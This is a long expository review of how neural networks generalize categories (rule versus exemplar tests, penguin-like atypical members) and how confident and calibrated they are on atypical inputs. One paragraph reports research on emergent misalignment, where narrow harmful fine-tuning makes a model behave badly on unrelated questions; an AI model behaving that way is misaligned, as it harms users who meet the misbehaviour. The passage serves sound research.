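Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test of whether a learner generalizes by rule or by exemplar. A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that explain the training labels, while an exemplar-based learner labels a new item by its similarity to the training items across all their features.

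The test uses two nonsense names for objects that vary in colour and shape. Green objects are daxes and purple ones are feps, whatever their shape. After training, the learner has to name a green circle, which it has never seen. The three conditions use different training objects.

| Condition | Training objects | Learner that uses a rule | Learner that uses similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax or fep | dax or fep |
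| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the names equally well, so the learner's answer depends on which feature it learns more easily. The zero-shot condition has no circles, and only colour distinguishes the names. The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles, which give a rule learner direct evidence that shape doesn't matter, since both diamonds and circles can be feps. But they give a learner that relies on similarity conflicting evidence about the green circle, which matches the dax in colour and one of the feps in shape.

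Partial exposure reproduces the choice between a wide and a narrow reading of a category. The wide reading, "green", and the narrow one, "green and diamond-shaped", both fit every dax in the training data, but only the wide one covers the green circle. A penguin poses much the same problem for a network that learns "bird" from songbirds and "mammal" from dogs and seals, because it has feathers like the songbirds and a swimming body like the seals. A network that relies on similarity might therefore label penguins better if the seal pictures were removed from its training data, which would give the zero-shot condition.

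Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on similarity as the accuracy that a learner loses under partial exposure:

$$\text{EvR} = A_{\text{zero shot}} - A_{\text{partial exposure}}$$

Each $A$ is the learner's accuracy on test items with the missing combination of features. EvR, short for "exemplar versus rule", is zero for a learner that uses a rule and grows with reliance on similarity. Subtracting from zero-shot accuracy keeps the measure from penalizing a network that never learned to recognize green. A second measure, feature-level bias, is accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5. It is positive if the learner relies more on the feature that determines the label and negative if it relies more on the distracting one.

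The simplest experiment replaced colour and shape with two coordinates, so every item was a point on a plane and neither feature was easier than the other. A linear classifier lost no accuracy under partial exposure. A Gaussian process, which predicts a point's label from its distances to the training points, lost a lot of accuracy. Small neural networks fell in between, and larger ones relied more on similarity. The linear classifier also lost accuracy when Dasgupta and colleagues gave it the product of the two coordinates as an extra feature. Adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero made it follow the rule again.

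In the text experiment, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, was trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The distracting feature was the word "film", which appears in about half the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. The network labelled 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% under partial exposure, an EvR of 0.54.

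The network's accuracy in the cue-conflict condition was 19.7%. Similarity alone can't explain a result so far below 50%, because a learner that weighted both features equally would be undecided. The result also shows that the word was much easier to learn than the sentiment of a review. Being undecided would explain a loss of about 34 percentage points, and the other 20 probably come from the easier feature.

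The image experiment separated these two causes. Dasgupta and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on six pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs labeled for attributes such as lipstick and blond hair. The loss under partial exposure was larger when the distracting attribute was easier to learn, but the trend across the six pairs implied some loss even when both attributes were equally easy. Network size made no consistent difference.

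Some of these losses were large enough to matter in practice. CelebA has few photographs of blond men. A small ResNet trained to recognize men labelled 75% of the blond men correctly when its training data contained no blond people, but 60% when the data included blond women. One trained to recognize blond hair labelled 68% of blond men correctly when its training data contained no dark-haired men, but 50% when it did. In both tasks, the added photographs didn't contradict the rule the network had learned without them, but they made it less accurate on blond men.

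A simpler explanation is that partial exposure creates a correlation between the distracting feature and the label, which networks then learn. To test this, the researchers built other training sets with the same correlation (0.58), and the loss nearly disappeared. This result isn't conclusive, because in the matched set for faces, a quarter of the items in one class had the combination being tested, so the network had already seen it. The control does show that the correlation alone doesn't determine the outcome. It also suggests that a few examples of the missing combination can greatly reduce the loss, as even 1% to 10% did on the plane.

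### Weights and context

A transformer, the design behind most language models, can learn a category in two ways. Training can store the category in the network's weights, or a user can put a few labelled examples in its context, the text it reads, without changing the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning.

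The first experiments used small transformers and artificial items. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature, so neither feature had an advantage. When the transformers learned fixed labels through their weights, they followed the rule completely on the combination of features missing from training, the opposite of what the claim about similarity predicts.

To test learning from context, Chan and colleagues trained other transformers on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so the transformers had to get the answer from the examples in the sequence. Either a rule or a comparison of similarities would have solved these sequences. When given a partial-exposure sequence, the transformers chose the label of the item that matched on one feature about as often as the label of the item that matched on the other. The sequence also contained a third label, so the even split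 wasn't random guessing.

Chan and colleagues next tested a language model with 70 billion parameters. They told it several times, in mixed order, that a red triangle and a red square were each a "hib" and that a blue square was a "fep". They then asked it to name a blue triangle, which is a "fep" by the colour rule. The model was already biased towards colour over shape, so the researchers compared its answers with a control that left out the red square, the item that makes shape uninformative. They repeated the comparison with shape as the deciding feature.

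The model followed the deciding feature more often than in the control, for both colour and shape, so its generalization from context was partly rule-based. Generalization was less rule-based in a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Adding layers to the small transformers did not lead them to use rules, but training them on sequences whose answers always followed a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that only large models learn to use them.

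### How both results can hold

Dasgupta and colleagues' networks learned through their weights and relied partly on similarity. Chan and colleagues' small transformers also learned through their weights and used a rule. A theory published two years later suggests how both can be right. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied simplified networks whose features stay fixed while training adjusts the last layer. For an item with features $z_1$ and $z_2$, such a network's score is a sum:

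$$f(z_1,z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1,z_2)$$

The network can store part of a label under each feature and part under their combination. The part stored under a combination helps only with items that have that combination. If the network has never seen a green circle, it can label one using only what it has stored under "green" and "circle". Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting error a memorization leak.

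They did not analyse the green circle, but their model gives a prediction for it. Let $a$ be the similarity between two objects that share one feature, on a scale where identical objects have a similarity of 1 and objects with nothing in common have 0. If the network represents colour and shape separately, $a$ is 0.5. If it mostly represents combinations, $a$ is close to 0. With +1 for "dax" and −1 for "fep", and the smallest weights that fit the training labels exactly, the green circle's scores are

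$$f_{\text{zero shot}} = \frac{a}{1-a}, \qquad f_{\text{partial exposure}} = \frac{2a^2}{1-2a^2}$$

| Similarity of objects that share one feature | Zero-shot score | Partial-exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A network that represents the features separately behaves exactly like a rule learner. As the network relies more on combinations of features, both scores fall, but the score under partial exposure falls faster and approaches zero, where the network is undecided. That score never becomes negative, so a network free of noise would still choose the label "dax". With photographs, however, a score of 0.02 could easily become negative, especially if shape is easier to learn than colour. The same way of learning can therefore look rule-based in one experiment and similarity-based in another.

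This fits the two sets of experiments fairly well. Chan and colleagues' items kept their two features in separate halves of a list, while the attributes of a face overlap in the same pixels. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested image networks on adding the hidden values of two pictures, and the networks' sums for new pairs were too small. Among networks that read pairs of handwritten digits, those given digits that were closer together made larger errors and represented the combination more strongly.

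But separate features can't be the whole explanation, because the points on a plane also had separate coordinates and small networks still lost accuracy on them. The two studies also differed in network design, number of classes and amount of training, and neither ran its networks on the other's data.

The design of transformers might contribute to the difference. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs do. Sensitivity is how often changing one part of the input changes the output. However, this tendency can't predict how a transformer will label the green circle. With two colours and two shapes, "dax if green" and "dax if green and diamond-shaped" have the same average sensitivity, because half of all single changes alter the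 answer under either rule.

The order in which transformers learn may matter more. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on text learn patterns involving a few words before patterns involving many. If the same holds for the features of an object, a transformer would learn about "green" before it learns about "green circle". It would then extend labels more widely early in training than after it has memorized combinations of features.

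### Later tests with language models

Chan and colleagues' results for small transformers suggest storing a category in the weights if we want a model to apply it by rule. Later research on pretrained models mostly favours putting the category in the context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented facts in two versions. In one, they stored the facts in the model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. In the other, they put the facts in its context.

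The facts described 110 real-world categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of their names. The model had to restate the facts, reverse them (from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds") and combine them into new conclusions. It generally did better when the facts were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers had a model write out conclusions from the facts and added those conclusions to the training data.

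One of their tests resembles the penguin case. For some categories, the model was told only which broader category they belonged to, such as that gruds are mammals, and had to infer their other properties. This remained hard even when all the facts were in the context. Unlike labelling, the test gives the category and asks about properties. Still, it suggests that a model can treat something as a member of a category without applying to it what the model has learned about other members.

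*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two ways of learning on formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by exact rules. Although the rules were exact, a model that had learned one language generalized well only to the nearest other language, whichever way it had learned.

Language models can also generalize too widely. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven. They could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would behave on that question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity for training and test questions more similarly when the two overlapped more. Learning can evidently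 spread far beyond the training examples and still follow similarity in feature space.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such results, because in its experiments the misbehaviour depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data, and an apparently instant recovery was largely due to response length. Both papers study a model's conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of how a network extends a label.

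### Why people get the penguin right

People also learn categories from limited examples, yet they often place an object in a different category from the one it most resembles. The best-known evidence comes from Lance Rips's *Similarity, Typicality, and Categorization* (1989). In one experiment, people considered a round object larger than the largest quarter they could imagine but smaller than the smallest pizza. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size and quarters are all made the same size.

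In another of Rips's experiments, people read about a bird-like animal that toxic waste had changed until it looked like an insect, although its offspring were normal. The readers judged the animal more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird.

In *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989), Frank Keil describes telling children similar stories. In one, doctors dye a raccoon black, give it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. The youngest children mostly said it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted that a coffee pot could become a bird feeder. The older children seem to have learned that an animal's origins matter more than its looks, and that this isn't true of household objects.

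A defender of similarity could reply that people compare animals by ancestry as well as by looks. The objection to this reply, as to adjustable feature weights, is that similarity can then explain any answer. *Respects for Similarity* and *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* (Hampton, 2000) both discuss this objection. It is weaker for networks, because researchers can measure distances in a network's feature space before looking at its labels.

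People don't simply apply rules either. In *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991), Allen and Brooks gave people a rule for sorting cartoon animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal belonged to one group if it had at least two of three listed features. After some practice, people were slower and made more mistakes in sorting a new animal when it closely resembled a practice animal from the other group, although they knew the rule and could see all three features. The purple circle affects how the green one is labeled in much the same way. Dasgupta and colleagues expected people to call the green circle a dax but collected no human answers, so it is unknown how much partial exposure would affect people.

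All this suggests that people extend labels further than networks do largely because they know more. Rips's participants knew about reproduction, and Keil's older children knew more about animals than the younger ones. A network trained on photographs has only an animal's appearance as evidence of its ancestry. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) likewise attributes people's ability to learn from few examples to expectations about the world that come from evolution and experience.

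Comparing people with a network that has similar knowledge would be a better test. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) came close with a number game. Players see up to four numbers that fit a hidden concept, such as 2, 4 and 6, and decide which other numbers up to 100 also fit. For 255 sets of examples, the researchers compared existing human answers with those of o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model surely knew what even numbers and multiples of five are.

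Given a single number, people generalized to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a mathematical property with it, whereas o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted a version of Tenenbaum and Griffiths's model to the answers, with a parameter for how strongly the player expects rules rather than ranges of neighbouring numbers. The best-fitting value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, so if anything, o1-mini relied on rules more strictly than people did, even though it generalized less.

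Of the versions Bazigaran and Sohn tried, the one that fitted o1-mini best picks the concept that makes the examples most probable, regardless of how plausible the concept was beforehand. Because smaller concepts make their examples more probable, this always favours the smallest concept that fits. A network that treated bird photographs this way would settle on "songbird, hawk or duck" without comparing anything by similarity. The result is evidence that learners with roughly equal knowledge can still generalize differently. But it comes from one older model, and the other three they tried behaved less systematically.

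It is also hard to tell whether a network knows more or generalizes differently, because earlier learning can change how it generalizes. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, trained a network on many small category tasks, each with a rule about one feature. The network could then learn new tasks of this kind from 32 examples in its context, but it did worse when the categories depended on two features at once. An untrained network could not learn either kind of task from context.

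*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a network whose earlier training gave it expectations about realistic tasks. Like people, the network learned some kinds of category rule less easily than others. Claude-v2, an early chatbot from Anthropic, did not show this pattern. Its training had given it far more general knowledge, so the amount of knowledge can't explain the difference, and what a learner has practised probably matters more.

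### Cases that no fact settles

The argument depends on there being a definite category that a network can fail to learn. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to doubt this in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He thought that our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or something else, because nobody had such an animal in mind when learning or teaching the word. He called this the open texture of a concept and held that most concepts about the world have it.

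Open texture is different from vagueness. People already disagree about whether bookends are furniture, while nobody disagrees about cats in the same way. A more exact definition could end the disagreement about bookends, but Waismann argued that more exact rules can't remove open texture, because someone could always come across an unforeseen case.

If he is right, some novel members are neither inside nor outside the intended category until someone decides. The clay pot that keeps food cool in some Dollar Street homes may be an example. Whoever first put "refrigerator" on a list of labels may never have thought about such pots, and might have answered either way if asked. In that case, a network that rejects the pot hasn't made a mistake, and benchmark makers who count the rejection as an error are themselves deciding that the label covers the pot.

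This only partly weakens the argument, which needs some members that are clearly inside the category but unlike the training data, such as penguins. People who put "bird" on a list of labels would have included penguins without hesitation, even if they weren't thinking of them at the time. Open texture matters most for new inventions and for objects from places that the label's authors didn't know. In those cases, an unexpected answer is not necessarily a failure of the network.

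It also affects how to interpret the partial-exposure test. "Dax" had no meaning before the experiment, and the training objects don't determine whether it covers green circles. The expected answer is correct only because the experimenters decided that colour determines the name. Uncertainty about the green circle is consistent with the evidence, so a high EvR measures the network's bias rather than its error.

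## How confident networks are when they mislabel atypical members

When a classifier labels a penguin a seal with low confidence, a team can still catch the mistake, for example by having a person check every photograph with a confidence below 80%. This check fails if the network's confidence is as high for the penguin as for real seals.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It is overconfident where its confidence is higher than its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

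$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network labels 100 photographs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 54 right (90%), and it gives the other 40 a confidence of 65% and gets 30 right (75%). The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points. The network is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second. The ECE averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so a high value doesn't by itself mean overconfidence.

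A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't rule out overconfidence on atypical members. For example, a classifier might give each of 1,000 bird photographs a confidence of 90%, and correctly label 760 of the 800 typical birds (95%) but only 140 of the 200 atypical ones (70%). Its overall accuracy is then 90%, the same as its confidence, so its ECE is zero. Yet it is overconfident by 20 points on the atypical birds. This is cancelled out in the ECE by underconfidence of 5 points on the typical birds, which are four times as numerous.

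### Surest about the penguin

A decision-bound model can be more confident about a mislabelled penguin than about any animal it was trained on. Take the earlier axis from songbird-like bodies to streamlined ones, with songbirds at 0, 1 and 2, sea mammals at 6, 6, 7 and 7, and no penguins. Put the boundary at 4 and let the score rise by 1.5 for each unit beyond it. The probability of "mammal" is then

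$$P(\text{mammal}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5(x-4)}}$$

A mammal at 6.5 gets 97.7% and the training mammals at 7 get 98.9%. An unseen penguin at 8.8 gets 99.9% because it lies farther from the boundary than the mammals do. Any confidence threshold that sent the penguin for human review would also send all the mammals.

The prototype model avoids part of this problem because its confidence levels off at the mammals' average, while the decision-bound model's keeps rising. Beyond that average, an item's similarity to each category's average falls by the same factor. The prototype model therefore gives the penguin a 99.6% probability of being a mammal, the same as an item exactly at the mammals' average.

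The decision-bound model's confidence depends on where the novel member falls. It would give an unfamiliar bird at 4 a 50% probability of being a bird, which is a reasonable level of uncertainty. Its most confident errors occur only when a bird lies beyond the mammals, on the side away from the other birds.

### How far confidence can grow

Something similar can happen in networks with many layers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general result for networks that use ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant.

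Now multiply every value in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point the input stays in one region for good, and the logit of each label $k$ follows a straight line:

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the logit that rises fastest pulls away from the rest. If two logits are $0.5\alpha$ and $0.3\alpha$, the gap between them is 2 when $\alpha$ is 10, and the confidence is 88%. When $\alpha$ is 50, the gap is 10 and the confidence is above 99.99%. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any starting input, some $\alpha$ brings the confidence as close to 100% as we like.

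The theorem requires that no region give two labels identical weights, because their logits would then never separate. Networks trained in the normal way almost always meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but multiplying the pixel values of a penguin photograph can only brighten it until every pixel is white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. It proves that confident answers exist far from the training data, but it doesn't prove that a network will be confident about a photograph of a penguin.

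*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports the same conclusion by analyzing training. It shows that when large, simple ReLU networks are trained by gradient descent, the standard method, their outputs approach straight lines as the input moves away from the origin in any direction.

This design produces high confidence far from the training items. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of an input's similarities to the training items. Far from all of those items, every similarity is close to zero, so the logits and the resulting probabilities are nearly equal. The exemplar model uses similar sums but divides each one by their total, so it labeled the novel penguin a mammal with 99.6% confidence. If we use its two scores, 0.4522 for "mammal" and 0.0017 for "bird", as softmax logits instead, the label is still "mammal", but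 the confidence is 61%.

Fixing overconfidence in ReLU networks requires changing the network itself, because if all the logits are rescaled by one fixed number, the fastest-growing logit still ends up largest. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their probability evenly across classes on images of noise and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. They report that confidence also fell on unrelated kinds of real images, while accuracy on the original task held up. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that becomes the most probable as inputs move away from the training data.

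### Missing features and the constant guess

Networks also show the opposite tendency. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed that networks detect novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features, which they called the familiarity hypothesis. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) summarises the reasoning. A network learns features that help it tell its training classes apart. A member of a new class has fewer of these features, so it usually produces much weaker activity in the network's last layer.

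Weaker features lower confidence. In the opening three-label example, a robin has logits of 8, 2 and 1 and a confidence of 99.7%. If its features were half as strong, and the network added no constants, the logits would be 4, 1 and 0.5 and the confidence would be 92.6%. At a tenth of the strength, the confidence would be 49%. The label stays "bird" throughout because it depends on the features' relative strengths, which don't change.

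In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network's outputs approach the best constant guess as its inputs become less like the training data. The best constant guess is the single answer that would minimise the training error if the network couldn't see its input. For a classifier, it gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training data, so 17 equally common labels would each get about 6%.

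Researchers in one study trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by new customers. To measure how different each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training set. The more different a test set was, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to a constant guess, which is the same for every input. Two of the comparisons used BREEDS tasks, one with 17 living-thing labels and one with 26 object labels, in which the test photographs come from subclasses absent from the training data.

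Kang and colleagues followed the features through the layers to find out why. A layer's weights respond strongly to only a limited set of directions in feature space. Features of training pictures lie mostly along those directions, but features of unfamiliar pictures lie partly outside them and so weaken from layer to layer. This leaves the sum of the constants that each layer adds, which came close to the constant guess in the networks the researchers examined.

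A network can become less confident and still be poorly calibrated. In the living-thing task, Santurkar and colleagues' ResNet-50 went from 92% correct on familiar subclasses to 58% on unseen ones. Its confidence would have to fall by about 34 points for it to stay as well calibrated as before. Kang and colleagues' plots also show averages over whole test sets, and an average can fall even if a network confidently mislabels some yurts or penguins.

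One study used this drift toward a constant guess in a task that gives +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often on unseen subclasses, because there it tended to predict a loss for every label (−3.5 with ten labels). A standard classifier did worse, but the comparison somewhat favors the new method because the classifier had no option to decline. A calibrated classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80% under these rewards, and the study did not give the standard classifier that rule.

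Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger features and outputs farther from the constant guess than ordinary digits did. A network that estimates age from faces gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise to the photographs. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### The features of a rival

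A network's confidence should fall when a novel member lacks the features the network responds to, and stay high or rise when the member has many such features but they are associated with another label. This is an inference from the mechanisms, since neither Hein and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested it on atypical members.

A hypothetical network with only two labels illustrates the difference. Each label's logit is the number of features in the picture that are typical of that label.

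| Animal | Bird features | Seal features | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 0 | bird, 98% |
| Kiwi, not in training | 1 | 0 | bird, 73% |
| Penguin, not in training | 1 | 4 | seal, 95% |
| Seal | 0 | 4 | seal, 98% |

The kiwi and the penguin have equally few typical bird features. The network recognizes nothing else in the kiwi, so its confidence is low, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. But the penguin's streamlined body, wet skin and icy background are all familiar, and they all raise the network's confidence in the label "seal".

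A novel member that shares features with a rival category is therefore hard to catch with any check that looks for missing familiarity. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* describes a related weakness in fault detection, where an item can be abnormal even though familiar features fill most of the picture. It proposes adding a separate score for what is new in the input. For the penguin, such a score would have to detect the beak, a feature the invented network didn't need for distinguishing the animals in its training data.

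### Confidence on atypical inputs

The best evidence on how confident networks are when they mislabel atypical members comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who use "atypical" to mean unlike the training data, not a poor example by people's standards. In one of their examples, a network confidently labels a picture of a toy hog that is unlike anything in its training data.

They tested standard image classifiers on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and RoBERTa on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the test items by atypicality, divided them into five equal groups and computed the ECE of each group. The table gives the results for the least and most atypical groups, and for the most atypical group after two kinds of correction.

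| Network and test | Most typical fifth | Most atypical fifth | Most atypical, one temperature | Most atypical, corrected for atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9% | 8.4% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 37.1% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

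The CIFAR-10 network is similar to the invented classifier whose average hid its errors. Its five groups, from typical to atypical, had ECEs of 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.9% and 14.2%. The ECE of all the pictures together can't exceed the average of these, 3.3%, so a team that looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the network was fairly well calibrated.

Even among pictures that received similar confidence, the network was less accurate on the atypical ones and more overconfident about them, so atypicality captures something that confidence alone does not. This comparison helps address the possibility that atypical pictures are just harder, since a network that gets nearly everything right with confidence near 100% has little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy, whatever the reason. Measuring atypicality by the distance to the five nearest training items, instead of by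 fitted distributions, gave the same general pattern.

The paper proves the same conclusion for a much simpler case, in which a linear classifier learns two labels from bell-shaped data and the true relation between inputs and labels has exactly the form the classifier assumes. Even so, if that relation is weak enough and the sample large enough, the classifier is overconfident, and more so for items farther from the centre. This overconfidence shrinks as the training set grows. It seems to come from estimating the weights with limited data, since nothing else in the setup is wrong.

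The differences are larger for rare classes. On a version of ImageNet where some classes have far fewer training photographs than others, a network's accuracy fell from 72% on the most common fifth of classes to 11% on the rarest fifth, while its ECE rose from 1.9% to 32.4%. These classes are whole labels with few photographs rather than rare subclasses under a common label, but in both cases the network has few examples to learn from.

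There is less evidence for language models. The only one tested was Alpaca-7B, a small early model, and the researchers measured a prompt's atypicality by how improbable it was. Longer texts are usually less probable, so this measure partly reflects length. On news articles, ECE showed little trend across the four groups (18.0%, 16.5%, 16.9% and 20.2%), although accuracy fell from 68% to 58%.

### Correcting for atypicality

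The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature, chosen on a separate set of labelled pictures. If a penguin's logits are 2 for "bird", 3 for "seal" and 1 for "fish", a temperature of 2 lowers the network's confidence in "seal" from 66.5% to 50.6% but doesn't change the label.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each group and found that the temperatures were higher for more atypical groups. A single temperature for all groups is therefore a compromise. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it lowered the ECE of the most atypical fifth from 5.4% to 3.3% but raised the ECE of the most typical fifth from 1.7% to 3.1%.

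Their own method lets the correction depend on the atypicality $a$ of the input. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the new probability of label $y$ is

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \phi(a)\,\log P(y\mid x) + S_y, \qquad \phi(a) = c_2a^2 + c_1a + c_0$$

The factor $\phi$ acts as an inverse temperature, so multiplying by 0.5 has the same effect as dividing by a temperature of 2. The scores $S_y$ raise or lower individual labels. If $\phi$ is 0.5 for the penguin and $S_{\text{bird}}$ is one point higher than the other two scores, "bird" gets the highest probability, 55%, so the method can change the label as well as the confidence. As $\phi$ approaches zero, the output approaches a fixed set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the picture. Kang and colleagues saw networks do much the same without this adjustment.

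This method has only three parameters plus one per label, but it did about as well on the balanced tests as a rival method with millions. It wasn't always better than a single temperature, as the CIFAR-100 row shows. On the unbalanced ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 11% to 32% on the rarest classes and lowered it from 72% to 63% on the most common. Part of the gain must come from fitting on a set in which all classes were equally common, which could shift the scores towards the rare ones.

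The researchers also tested the correction on a classifier of skin conditions whose results varied with patients' skin tone. Without using any information about skin tone, it brought the ECE of the worst-served group to 7.2%. Two other corrections, one of which did use skin tone, achieved 6.2% for their best-served group. This suggests that the correction may also help with subclasses that nobody has labelled.

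Atypicality also affects methods that return a set of labels instead of just one. These methods can guarantee that the set contains the right label 95% of the time on average. On ImageNet, two standard versions met this target overall but fell short on atypical pictures. Using separate thresholds for pictures grouped by atypicality and confidence reduced the shortfall.

None of this helps much when an atypical member resembles members of another category, because an input counts as atypical only if it is improbable under every label. A penguin whose features land among those of seals is typical by this measure, so the correction would treat the network's label "seal" as reliable. The experiments also drew their fitting and test pictures from ordinary test sets without holding out any subclass, so they did not test how the fitted curve behaves on an entirely new kind of bird.

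### Learning from people's doubts

Networks normally learn from labels that express no doubt at all. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead trained eight types of network on the spread of human answers in CIFAR-10H. The training error for a photograph $x$ is

$$-\sum_c P_{\text{people}}(c\mid x)\,\log P_{\text{network}}(c\mid x)$$

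which is smallest when the network's probabilities match people's answers. If 80% of people see a bird and 20% a frog, the best output is 80% and 20%, not 100% "bird".

These networks were much less confident when wrong, and only slightly less confident when right, than the same networks trained on single labels. The most relevant test used ImageNet classes that CIFAR-10's labels don't obviously cover, counting zebras as horses, and ibexes and gazelles as deer. Accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 51.4%, but the average $-\log P$ for the expected label, which penalizes confident errors heavily, fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

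A network that gave each of the ten labels a probability of 10% would score 2.3. The networks trained on single labels scored worse than that, even though they chose the expected label about half the time, so they must have made some very confident errors. When trained on people's answers, the networks scored clearly below 2.3.

Some of the responses counted as errors may be correct. An ibex is a wild goat and a gazelle is an antelope, so a network that does not label them as deer is arguably right. Confidently rejecting the deer label would then inflate both scores. The improvement still suggests that the networks became less confident about unfamiliar animals, whatever the right label is.

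The networks may not have needed to learn how unsure people were about each photograph. After further training on single labels, one network, VGG, had an error of 0.54 measured against human answers. The error was 0.42 when the target for each photograph was the average of people's answers for its category, and 0.34 when the target was people's answers for that photograph. On newer photographs with ordinary labels, category averages and individual answers gave VGG nearly equal errors (0.51 and 0.49), and category averages did slightly better for another network. Much of the benefit may come from learning which categories people confuse, for example that they mistake cats for dogs more often than for trucks.

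People agree that a clear picture of a penguin shows a bird, so a network trained on their answers would learn to label it a bird with high confidence. A network that has never seen a penguin has no basis for that confidence, so lower confidence would be better calibrated, though less like people's answers.

### What current models say about their confidence

A language model's confidence can be measured from the probability it assigns to the words in its answer, or from the number it gives when asked how confident it is. Recent studies mostly examine the stated number because users of closed models often can't see the word probabilities.

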